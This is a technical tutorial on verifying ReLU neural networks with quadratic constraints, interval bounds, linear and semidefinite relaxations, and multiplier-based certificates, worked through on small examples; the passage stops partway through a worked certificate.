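# Quadratic constraints for the ReLU: exact description, convex relaxation and the role of interval bounds

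## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network, and why are relaxations needed?

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks apply one at every hidden neuron, and in such a network the ReLUs are the only nonlinear steps. Verifying a network means proving a statement about its output for every input in some set, including untested ones, and the ReLUs make this hard. One family of methods uses quadratic constraints. It describes each ReLU exactly by two linear inequalities and a quadratic equation, then relaxes that description until a convex optimisation solver can handle it.

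The property to prove depends on how the network is used. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that reads traffic signs for an autonomous car, where small changes to the picture should not change the answer. For networks that control a physical system, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that the system settles at its resting point, or that it never enters an unsafe state. Proving most of these properties means showing that some number computed by the network stays positive over a whole region of inputs.

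### The worst margin over a box

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation y. The ReLU then gives the neuron's output, the post-activation z = max(0, y). The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

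Now take an image that the network classifies correctly and let every pixel change by at most ε. The allowed images form a box: pixel j ranges from its original value minus ε to its original value plus ε, independently of the others. For any image x in the box, the margin against a rival class is

margin(x) = score of the true class − score of the rival class.

Verification means finding the smallest margin anywhere in the box for each rival class, which takes nine separate minimisations if there are ten classes. If the smallest margin is positive for every rival, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, equivalently subtract in the opposite order and maximise, so they need an upper bound below zero.

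### Why attacks prove nothing when they fail

An obvious first test is to attack the network. A standard attack starts from many points in the box, moves each in the direction that lowers the margin, and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. If the attack finds an image with a negative margin, the network is not robust there. If it finds none, the margin may still be negative at a point the attack did not check. Checking only the corners of the box for a 28 × 28 grey image would take 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations, and the image with the smallest margin need not be at a corner.

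This is also a practical worry. Raghunathan and colleagues recount how one published defence, based on transforming the inputs, was broken within five days, and how a single paper broke seven defences from one 2018 conference. All of them had seemed robust to the attacks that existed when they were written up.

### Exact verification is NP-complete

Ideally, an exact method would decide whether the box contains an input that violates the requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete, and their proof shows where the difficulty lies.

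If we know whether each ReLU is on (z = y) or off (z = 0), every neuron is a linear function of the input. The remaining problem is to minimise a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The hard part is therefore finding the right on/off pattern among the 2ⁿ possible patterns for n ReLUs.

No polynomial-time algorithm can verify ReLU networks in general (unless P = NP), because a known hard problem can be translated into a network. Sälzer and Lange use 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 exactly when at least one of the three terms is true. A second expression, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, which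 rules out inputs that are neither true nor false. The problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact solver and tested it on prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, included an earlier proof of the same result, but its version of the second expression also allowed values strictly between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange fixed that error and a gap in the other half of the proof.

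*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an even shorter construction. It assigns each node i of a graph an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 and sums ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|, over all edges. The sum is convex in each input separately, and moving an input to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers it, so the maximum is reached with every input at 0 or 1. There, the sum is the number of edges between nodes at 0 and nodes at 1. Maximising this small network over a box therefore solves Max-Cut, which is NP-hard.

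Soltanalian proves that exact verification can remain hard after small random changes to a network's weights. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on all networks, even after random noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ is added to every weight and bias. This is a worst-case theorem, and he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

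Even approximating the answer can be hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that estimating the worst output to within a fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard, even for networks four neurons wide that are applied repeatedly to their own output. A fast method can therefore be accurate on many networks, but not on all of them.

### What a relaxation proves

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU is not convex because the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on it, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. A convex relaxation replaces the true set of possible neuron values with a larger convex set and minimises the same margin over it. This makes the minimisation easier to solve, since every local minimum of a convex problem is a global one.

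Let S be the true set, R the larger set, and m(S) and m(R) the smallest margins over them. Every point of S is also in R, so m(R) ≤ m(S). If m(R) is positive, m(S) is positive too, and robustness is proved. If m(R) is negative, we can't determine from its value alone whether the minimising point belongs to S and is a real violation, or belongs only to the part of R that the relaxation added, in which case no input produces it.

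A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and the argument just given proves soundness. It is *complete* if, with enough time, it always either proves the network safe or finds an input that violates the requirement. A verifier that only solves a relaxation is sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers achieve completeness by splitting the problem into cases, based on whether a ReLU is on or off or on which part of the box the input lies in, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

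In practice people combine the two. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, usually starts with an attack and then makes one quick pass with a relaxation. If neither settles the question, it runs a branch-and-bound search, which splits the box into smaller boxes and bounds the margin on each. The search has a time limit, so even a complete verifier may return "unknown".

### Interval arithmetic on one neuron

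Most relaxations start from proven limits l ≤ y ≤ u on each pre-activation. Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to get them. Take a neuron with two inputs, centred at 0.5 and 0.2, with ε = 0.1, and let

y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2, with 0.4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3.

The smallest value of y comes from the smallest x₁, because its weight is positive, and the largest x₂, because its weight is negative. This gives l = 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.3. The opposite choice gives u = 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7. For boxes of this kind, a quicker way to get the same bounds is to start from the value at the centre, 0.2, then subtract and add the most that y can move either way, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5.

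The same rule applies to the next layer, with the post-activation ranges (here 0 to 0.7) in place of the pixel ranges. The limits stay valid but usually get looser with depth, because interval arithmetic treats the neurons of a layer as if they could take their extreme values independently, although they all depend on the same input.

### The triangle relaxation

With l = −0.3 and u = 0.7 the neuron is unstable: some allowed inputs switch it on and others switch it off. Over this range its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing the graph is the triangle with those three corners. The formula, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives it, consists of three linear inequalities:

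z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The third bounds z above by the line through the two end points of the graph, which in the example gives z ≤ 0.7(y + 0.3). The triangle is loosest at y = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to 0.21. Replacing every unstable ReLU in a network by its triangle turns verification into a linear program. α,β-CROWN simplifies further by keeping the upper line and a single lower line z ≥ αy, with α anywhere between 0 and 1, so that it can propagate bounds through the whole network with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

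To see the sign argument at work, add a second neuron whose weights and bias are twice those of the first, so that its pre-activation is always 2y. Call the outputs z₁ and z₂, and let the margin be 0.3 + z₂ − z₁. Since z₂ is always twice z₁, the margin really equals 0.3 + z₁, and its smallest value is 0.3. Here is what the different methods make of it:

- Interval arithmetic combines the smallest z₂, which is 0, with the largest z₁, which is 0.7. Its bound is −0.4, which decides nothing.
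- The linear program with triangles finds its minimum at y = 0, with z₂ = 0 and z₁ = 0.21. Its bound is 0.09, which is a proof.

If the constant is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the true worst margin is 0.1 and the network is still robust, but the linear program returns −0.11. It attains this value at a point with z₁ = 0.21 and y = 0, which no input produces.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the triangle, which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, is the best convex relaxation of a single neuron. However, relaxing neurons one at a time limits how tight the overall relaxation can be.

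### Why tightness matters, and what lies beyond linear programs

The bound of −0.11 above fails to certify a network that is robust. A user who gets such a bound can leave the network uncertified or search over cases. The toy example needs only two cases: where y ≤ 0, both outputs are zero and the margin is 0.1, and where y ≥ 0, the margin is 0.1 + y. With hundreds of unstable neurons, there may be too many cases to check. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that earlier exact methods could need several hours or more for one image on a network of about 100 hidden units. Solvers have improved a great deal since, as the yearly verification competitions document, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026), which is motivated by vehicles, surgical robots and aircraft controllers, adds that a safe system that nobody can certify may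 have to run on expensive, conservative fallbacks.

A tighter relaxation addresses the cause of the problem, and semidefinite programs are the main candidate. A symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite if vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if X = BBᵀ for some matrix B. A 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and both off-diagonal entries equal to b is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b². For example, a = 1, b = 2, c = 4 meets these conditions, but lowering c to 3 violates the last one, and v = (2, −1) then gives vᵀXv = 4 − 8 + 3 = −1.

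A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of the entries of a matrix, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. The problem is convex because, for each fixed v, the condition vᵀXv ≥ 0 is a linear inequality in X. There are infinitely many vectors v, and together their inequalities enforce quadratic relations such as ac ≥ b², where a and c are diagonal entries and b is the off-diagonal entry that links them. No finite list of linear inequalities can reproduce such a relation. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers, run in polynomial time, but according to Zhang and colleagues the time per iteration scales roughly with the cube of the matrix dimension, which grows with the number of neurons.

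## How do two inequalities and one quadratic equality describe a ReLU exactly?

Whatever the pre-activation y of a ReLU, the output z = max(0, y) is the only number that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The two inequalities are linear. The equation, called the complementarity equality, holds exactly when z or z − y is zero. This description uses only polynomials of degree one and two, with no maximum or case distinction. Raghunathan and colleagues built their relaxation on it, and *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) credits them as the first to turn a quadratic description of the ReLU into a semidefinite program.

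### The proof

Suppose z = max(0, y). A maximum is at least as large as both of its arguments, so z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y. It also equals one of them, so either z or z − y is zero, and therefore z(z − y) = 0.

Conversely, suppose the three constraints hold. A product of two real numbers is zero only if one of them is zero, so either z = 0 or z = y. If z = 0, the constraint z ≥ y gives y ≤ 0, so max(0, y) = 0 = z. If z = y, the constraint z ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0, so max(0, y) = y = z.

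The neuron from the previous section had a pre-activation y that ranged from −0.3 to 0.7. At y = −0.3, the equality allows z to be 0 or −0.3, and z ≥ 0 rules out −0.3. At y = 0.7, the equality allows z to be 0 or 0.7, and z ≥ y rules out 0.

### Two lines, with the wrong half of each cut away

With y plotted horizontally and z vertically, the equality alone describes two lines that cross at the origin, the horizontal axis z = 0 and the diagonal z = y. The ReLU's graph is the left half of the axis and the right half of the diagonal. The constraint z ≥ 0 removes the left half of the diagonal, which lies below the axis, and z ≥ y removes the right half of the axis, which lies below the diagonal.

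Control theorists call the region between the two lines the *sector* [0, 1]. A function lies in this sector if its output z is always between 0 and its input y, which means that z(z − y) ≤ 0. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, point out that the ReLU lies exactly on the sector's boundary, so the inequality becomes the equation z(z − y) = 0.

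The smooth function tanh also lies in the sector [0, 1], but not on the boundary of any sector, so sector constraints can only enclose its graph. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) therefore fit quadratic inequalities to sample points of such a function and then prove that each inequality holds over the whole range of interest. For the ReLU, they keep the exact description and look for improvements in tighter bounds and in constraints that couple several neurons.

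### What happens when one constraint is missing

None of the three constraints is redundant. Leaving out any one of them admits points that no ReLU can produce:

| Constraint left out | False point it had excluded | Why the point passes | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | y = −1, z = −1 | z ≥ y holds, and −1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| z ≥ y | y = 1, z = 0 | z ≥ 0 holds, and 0 × (−1) = 0 | 1 |
| z(z − y) = 0 | y = 0, z = 1 | z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y both hold | 0 |

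Leaving out an inequality adds only half a line of false points, whereas leaving out the equality adds the entire region above the graph.

We can weaken the equality to z(z − y) ≤ 0 if we keep both inequalities. The inequalities make z and z − y non-negative, so their product cannot be negative, and the weakened constraint forces it to be zero.

### Equivalent forms

Multiplying out the equality gives z² = yz, the form used by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*. This form makes it easy to see the two products a relaxation must handle: the square of the output, z², and the output times the pre-activation, yz.

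Brown and colleagues use a different pair of variables. They keep the positive part z and replace the pre-activation by the negative part v = z − y. The three constraints become

z ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, zv = 0,

and y = z − v recovers the pre-activation. A neuron with y = 0.7 has z = 0.7 and v = 0, and a neuron with y = −0.3 has z = 0 and v = 0.3. In general v = max(0, −y), and z + v is the absolute value of y. In the plane of z and v, the graph of the ReLU turns into the two non-negative half-axes.

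In this positive/negative split, the equality zv = 0 prevents z and v from increasing together. Adding the same number t to both leaves y = z − v unchanged, so without the equality a neuron with y = 0 could have z = v = t for any t ≥ 0. The change of variables is linear and reversible, so it makes the exact problem neither easier nor harder. It is useful because both variables are non-negative, as required by completely positive programs, an exact but intractable convex form of the problem. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same split to derive linear bounds for much larger networks.

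A *leaky* ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, cover it with the general function z = max(αy, βy), where α < β, and describe it by

z ≥ αy, z ≥ βy, (z − αy)(z − βy) = 0.

The ordinary ReLU has α = 0 and β = 1. The proof is the same as before, because the equality makes z either αy or βy and the inequalities make it the larger one. With α = 0.1, β = 1 and y = −2, the candidates are −0.2 and −2, and z ≥ αy leaves only −0.2. The substitution z = αy + (β − α)w reduces the leaky case to the ordinary one. The equality becomes (β − α)² w(w − y) = 0 and the inequalities become w ≥ y and w ≥ 0, so w is the output of an ordinary ReLU with the same pre-activation.

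*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses another exact description, taken from the verifier MIPVerify, with a binary variable δ. Given bounds l ≤ 0 ≤ u on y, it requires z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ uδ and z ≤ y − l(1 − δ). Setting δ = 1 forces z = y, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0. Unlike the quadratic description, this one needs interval bounds and an integer variable.

### A whole network as one program

A network is a collection of ReLUs joined by linear equations, so we can describe it by repeating the three constraints for every hidden neuron. Together with the input box and the margin, these constraints form a *quadratically constrained quadratic program* (QCQP), an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are polynomials of degree at most two. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives a version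 with biases, which has the following parts.

- The objective is the margin, which we minimise. It is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs: their weights are the true class's output weights minus the rival's, and the constant is the difference of the two biases.
- Each hidden neuron contributes z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0, where y is its pre-activation.
- Each input x with lowest value l and highest value u contributes (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.

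The input constraint (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0 holds exactly when x lies between l and u, because outside that interval both factors have the same sign and their product is positive. For a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, the value 0.5 gives 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01 and satisfies the constraint, while 0.7 gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and does not. Two linear inequalities would describe the same interval. Using the quadratic form x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu instead makes no difference to the exact program, but it limits x², which is useful once a semidefinite relaxation treats x² as a separate variable. Ueda and colleagues add similar inequalities for the hidden neurons' outputs. Every true solution already satisfies them, so they also leave the exact minimum unchanged.

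For the two-neuron example of the previous section, with y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2 and a second pre-activation of 2y, the program is:

minimise 0.1 + z₂ − z₁

subject to

z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ y, z₁(z₁ − y) = 0,

z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 2y, z₂(z₂ − 2y) = 0,

(x₁ − 0.4)(x₁ − 0.6) ≤ 0, (x₂ − 0.1)(x₂ − 0.3) ≤ 0.

The minimum of the exact program is the true worst margin, 0.1. The linear program's bound of −0.11 comes from a point where z₁(z₁ − y) = 0.0441. The exact program excludes this point because it requires that product to be 0.

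The pre-activations do not need to be separate variables. Substituting the formula for y into the first neuron's equality gives z₁² = 2x₁z₁ − 3x₂z₁ − 0.2z₁, which contains products of the neuron's output and the inputs. In a deeper network, each equality contains the square of one neuron's output and the products of that output with the outputs of the previous layer. Without separate variables for the pre-activations, a network with 784 pixels and 100 hidden neurons has 884 variables, 784 input constraints, 200 linear inequalities and 100 quadratic equalities.

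Brown and colleagues join the layers with linear equations that set z − v for each neuron equal to its weighted sum plus bias. The ReLUs add only the sign constraints and the equations zv = 0. The input set can be any bounded polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, such as a box.

Because all the constraints are polynomials, we can also state verification as a question about polynomials. A number m is a valid lower bound on the margin exactly when the polynomial "margin − m" is non-negative at every point that satisfies the constraints. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) uses this formulation for networks with one hidden layer and looks for certificates of non-negativity that a computer can find efficiently.

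### All the difficulty lies in the equality

An exact reformulation leaves the problem as hard as before in the worst case, but it gathers the difficulty in one place.

Without the complementarity equalities, the problem would be convex, because the objective and the inequalities on the neurons are linear and each input constraint describes an interval. Each equality requires z = 0 or z = y, so n equalities encode the 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

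The input constraint and the equality are both quadratic, but only the input constraint is convex. The function x² − (l + u)x + lu curves upwards because the coefficient of x² is positive, so the points where it is at most zero form a convex set. The function z² − yz curves upwards along the line y = 0, where it equals z², but downwards along the line y = 2z, where it equals −z². Its matrix has diagonal entries 0 and 1 and off-diagonal entries −½, so it fails the test ac ≥ b² for a positive semidefinite matrix.

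Weakening the equality to z(z − y) ≤ 0 does not make the constraint convex. The points (y, z) = (−1, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy the weaker constraint, but their midpoint (0.5, 1) violates it, since z(z − y) = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 there. Linear relaxations avoid this problem by dropping the equality. As Zhang and colleagues observe, they can only approximate it from outside with linear bounds.

### Without interval bounds there is no upper limit on z

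The exact description holds for every real y and needs no interval bounds. A convex relaxation of a single neuron does need them, because the smallest convex set containing the whole graph of the ReLU is

z ≥ max(0, y),

with no upper limit on z at all.

To see why, take any M > 0 and join the graph points (−M, 0) and (M, M) by a straight line. A convex set that contains the graph must contain this whole segment, including its midpoint (0, M/2). At y = 0, where the true output is 0, the set therefore contains z = 5 (take M = 10) and z = 500 (take M = 1000). At any other y, the segment has height (y + M)/2 once M is at least |y|, and this height grows without limit as M does. The set must also contain the vertical line between the graph and the segment, so it contains every point above the graph. The smallest such set contains nothing else, because the region z ≥ max(0, y) is convex and contains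 the graph.

The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y alone describe this region exactly, so making the constraints convex in this way discards the equality. The same happens in the split variables, where the graph consists of the two non-negative half-axes in the plane of z and v, and the smallest convex set containing them is the entire quadrant z ≥ 0, v ≥ 0.

The loss matters when an output enters the margin with a minus sign. In the two-neuron example, the margin is 0.1 + z₂ − z₁. If the only constraints are z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ y, z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 2y, we can fix z₂ and increase z₁ without limit, so the lower bound on the margin is minus infinity.

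Interval bounds fix this by limiting how far apart the segment's end points can be. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes the region above the graph as an infinite wedge, which the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) cuts down to the triangle relaxation. In the split variables, this line is z/u + v/(−l) = 1. When l = −M and u = M, every point in the triangle satisfies z + v ≤ M. At y = 0 we have z = v, so z ≤ M/2, which is the height of the midpoint found above.

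## How is the quadratic equality turned into a convex constraint?

If we replace the products z² and yz in the complementarity equality with new variables, the equality becomes linear. The requirement that the new variables equal those products is nonconvex, but we can replace it with a weaker, convex one. Optimisers call this technique *lifting*.

### Lifting one neuron

Put 1, y and z into a vector v = (1, y, z) and multiply every entry by every other. The result is the 3 × 3 matrix P = vvᵀ:

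| | 1 | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | y | z |
| **y** | y | y² | yz |
| **z** | z | yz | z² |

Following Raghunathan and colleagues, write P[y] for the entry in the position of y, P[yz] for the entry in the position of yz, and so on. In this notation the description of the ReLU becomes

P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ P[y], P[z²] = P[yz], P[1] = 1.

All four constraints are linear in the entries of P. They are still exact if P has the form vvᵀ, which holds when P is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

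The rank condition is not convex. The ReLU's graph contains the points (y, z) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1), whose vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The average of their two matrices has the rows (1, 0, ½), (0, 1, ½) and (½, ½, ½). This matrix has rank two, and its entries are no longer products, since P[y] is 0 but P[y²] is 1.

The semidefinite relaxation removes the rank constraint and keeps the requirement that P be positive semidefinite. Zhang (2020) explains in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that the lifted form puts all the nonconvexity of the ReLU in the rank constraint, so removing it leaves a convex problem.

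### Which points the relaxation keeps and which it adds

The relaxation is sound because it keeps every true point. The matrix vvᵀ of a true point is positive semidefinite, since aᵀ(vvᵀ)a = (aᵀv)² ≥ 0 for any vector a. It also satisfies the linear constraints, which are the ReLU's constraints rewritten.

Probability gives a convenient way to see the false points. Every positive semidefinite P with P[1] = 1 lists the means and second moments of some pair of random numbers y and z, which is why P is called the moment matrix. P[y] is the mean of y and P[y²] is the mean of y². A true point is a pair with no randomness. For all other pairs, the relaxation checks the ReLU's constraints only on average, and this lets in two sorts of error:

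- *Mixtures of true points.* The averaged matrix above describes a coin toss between (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Its means are P[y] = 0 and P[z] = ½, although the true output at y = 0 is 0. No convex relaxation can avoid such mixtures.
- *Pairs that break the ReLU's rules in individual outcomes.* Let y and z both equal 1 or both equal −1, with equal probability. The product z(z − y) is always zero, but z is negative half the time. The relaxation only sees that the mean of z is 0, so it accepts the pair. The means (0, 0) happen to be a true point, but P[z²] is 1 where it should be 0, and in a deeper network the next layer's constraints can involve this entry.

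### The upper limit on the output

The relaxation limits z from above even though none of its linear constraints does so directly. To find the limit, start from the identity

(2z − y)² = y² + 4z(z − y).

After lifting, the last term contributes 4(P[z²] − P[yz]), which is zero. The mean of (2z − y)² is therefore P[y²]. The square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the square (for a moment matrix, this follows from positive semidefiniteness), so (2P[z] − P[y])² ≤ P[y²]. Rearranging gives

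P[z] ≤ (P[y] + √P[y²]) / 2.

The true ReLU satisfies z = (y + |y|)/2. The relaxation thus allows everything up to the value obtained by replacing |y| with √P[y²].

No smaller limit is possible for given values of P[y] and P[y²]. Let s = √P[y²], and let y be either s or −s, with probabilities chosen so that its mean is P[y]. Then z = max(0, y) equals s with probability (1 + P[y]/s)/2 and is otherwise 0, so its mean is exactly (P[y] + s)/2.

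How loose the relaxation is depends entirely on P[y²]. Suppose P[y] = 0.5, so the true output is 0.5. If P[y²] is 0.25, the upper limit on z is 0.5 and the relaxation is exact. If P[y²] is 1, the limit is 0.75, and if P[y²] is 4, it is 1.25. Positive semidefiniteness gives only a lower limit, P[y²] ≥ P[y]². If nothing limits P[y²] from above, z can be arbitrarily large, and the equality no longer excludes anything from the region z ≥ max(0, y).

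The upper limit on P[y²] must come from known bounds on y. When l ≤ y ≤ u, lifting (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0 gives P[y²] ≤ (l + u)P[y] − lu, which for the interval [−1, 1] is P[y²] ≤ 1.

### The same limit as a picture

Raghunathan and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument. Since P is positive semidefinite, it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B. The three rows of B are vectors, which we can call **e**, **y** and **z**, and the entries of P are their dot products:

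- P[1] = **e**·**e** = 1, so **e** has length one.
- P[y] = **e**·**y** and P[z] = **e**·**z**. If **e** points upwards, these are the heights of **y** and **z**.
- P[y²] = **y**·**y** is the squared length of **y**, and P[yz] = **y**·**z**.

P has rank one exactly when all three vectors lie on one line. The relaxation allows them to point in different directions.

The lifted equality means that **z**·(**z** − **y**) = 0, so **z** is perpendicular to **z** − **y**. The triangle with corners at the origin, the tip of **y** and the tip of **z** thus has a right angle at the tip of **z**. By Thales's theorem, the tip of **z** lies on the sphere whose diameter is the vector **y**. The sphere's centre is ½**y**, at height P[y]/2, and its radius is √P[y²]/2. Its top is therefore at height (P[y] + √P[y²])/2, which is the limit found above. The inequalities P[z] ≥ 0 and P[z] ≥ P[y] cut off the lower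 part of the sphere.

Zhang starts from the weaker constraint z(z − y) ≤ 0, which lets **z** lie inside the sphere as well as on it. The top of the sphere does not move, so the limit on z stays the same.

In this picture, the relaxation becomes looser as **y** tilts away from **e** at a fixed height. When **y** has height 0.5 and no tilt, its length is 0.5 and the top of the sphere is at 0.5, the true output. At a tilt of 60°, **y** must have length 1 to reach the same height, and the top of the sphere rises to 0.75. Limiting P[y²] limits the length of **y**, and therefore how far it can tilt at a given height.

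### Several neurons and layers

For a network, the vector v contains 1, the inputs and the outputs of all hidden neurons. P is again the matrix of all pairwise products of v's entries. As in the exact program, the pre-activations don't need separate entries.

Let neuron j have bias bⱼ and weights wⱼₖ on the outputs zₖ of the previous layer (for the first hidden layer, the zₖ are the inputs). With biases included, as in the version by Ueda and colleagues, the relaxation minimises the margin

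c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼP[zⱼ], summed over the last hidden layer,

subject to the following constraints:

- for each hidden neuron, P[zⱼ] ≥ 0 and P[zⱼ] ≥ Σₖ wⱼₖP[zₖ] + bⱼ;
- for each hidden neuron, P[zⱼ²] = Σₖ wⱼₖP[zₖzⱼ] + bⱼP[zⱼ];
- for each input x between l and u, P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu;
- for the whole matrix, P[1] = 1 and P is positive semidefinite.

Both Raghunathan and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues also impose the third kind of constraint on the hidden neurons' outputs.

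In the two-neuron example, v = (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂) and P is a 5 × 5 matrix. The first neuron's lifted equality is

P[z₁²] = 2P[x₁z₁] − 3P[x₂z₁] − 0.2P[z₁].

In a network with 784 pixels and 100 hidden neurons, P has 885 rows and columns. Even though P is symmetric, it has 392,054 unknown entries in place of the original 884 variables.

Each neuron has its own sphere, whose diameter is the vector representing its pre-activation, bⱼ**e** + Σₖ wⱼₖ**z**ₖ. Neurons that share inputs have related diameters, so their outputs cannot vary independently.

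The picture also explains why bounds on the inputs alone keep the program finite. A vector from the origin to a point on a sphere is never longer than the diameter through the origin, so P[zⱼ²] is at most the squared length of the pre-activation vector. That vector is a weighted sum of vectors from the previous layer, whose lengths are already limited. Ueda and colleagues turn this into an explicit estimate:

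P[zⱼ²] ≤ (bⱼ² + Σₖ wⱼₖ²)(1 + Σₖ P[zₖ²]).

Applied layer by layer, the estimate stays finite, but it can grow quickly with depth.

Requiring the whole matrix to be positive semidefinite is the computationally demanding part, so *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) imposes this condition only on selected 2 × 2 blocks and uses the triangle relaxation instead of the lifted equality. Even with the equality, blocks of that size would give a weaker bound than the full matrix. For one neuron with P[z²] = P[yz], the 2 × 2 conditions give only z ≤ √P[y²], which at y = 0 is twice the limit from the full matrix.

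### Proving a bound with multipliers

DeepSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, approaches the same problem from the other side. Instead of searching for the worst matrix P, it searches for an algebraic proof that the output cannot exceed some number d. The idea is to multiply each known constraint by a number, called a *multiplier*, and add up the results. Control theorists know this as the S-procedure. For one neuron with l ≤ y ≤ u there are four constraints:

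| Constraint | Multiplier | Allowed sign |
|---|---|---|
| (y − l)(u − y) ≥ 0 | γ | γ ≥ 0 |
| z(y − z) = 0 | λ | any |
| z ≥ 0 | η | η ≥ 0 |
| z − y ≥ 0 | ν | ν ≥ 0 |

A negative multiplier would reverse an inequality, but it does no harm to an equation, because any multiple of zero is zero. Now subtract the weighted constraints from d − z and call what is left the remainder:

R(y, z) = d − z − γ(y − l)(u − y) − λz(y − z) − ηz − ν(z − y).

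Suppose R is non-negative for all real numbers y and z, including pairs that no ReLU produces. At a true point, the subtracted terms are all non-negative, so adding them back to R gives d − z ≥ 0, or z ≤ d.

R is a quadratic polynomial, so we can write it as vᵀMv with v = (1, y, z) and a symmetric matrix M. R is non-negative everywhere exactly when M is positive semidefinite. The entries of M depend linearly on d and the multipliers, so finding the smallest provable d is also a semidefinite program.

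For a whole network, DeepSDP adds together a matrix for the input constraints, one for the neurons and one for the claim to prove. Fazlyab and colleagues use the opposite sign convention and require the sum to be negative semidefinite. For the network with 784 pixels and 100 hidden neurons, the unknowns are 784 multipliers for the inputs, 300 for the neurons, and d. These are far fewer than the entries of P, but M still has 885 rows and columns.

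Azuma and colleagues allow only λ ≥ 0, which relaxes the equality to P[z²] ≤ P[yz]. This makes no difference for the four constraints above, because the coefficient of z² in R is λ and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative diagonal entry, so λ ≥ 0 holds anyway. A negative λ is possible only when other constraints also contribute to the coefficient of z², as interval bounds on hidden outputs do. Similarly, η or ν may take either sign for a neuron known to be always off or always on.

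### A worked certificate

Take y in [−1, 1]. The output is then at most 1, and the following identity proves it:

1 − z = ½(1 − y²) + (zy − z²) + ½(1 − z)² + ½(y − z)².

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The constants ½ and ½ add up to 1. The y² terms (−½ and +½), the yz terms (+1 and −1) and the z² terms (−1, +½ and +½) all cancel. The only other term is −z, from ½(1 − z)², so the total is 1 − z.

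Each term on the right is non-negative at every true point:

- ½(1 − y²) is the interval constraint (y + 1)(1 − y) ≥ 0 with multiplier γ = ½.
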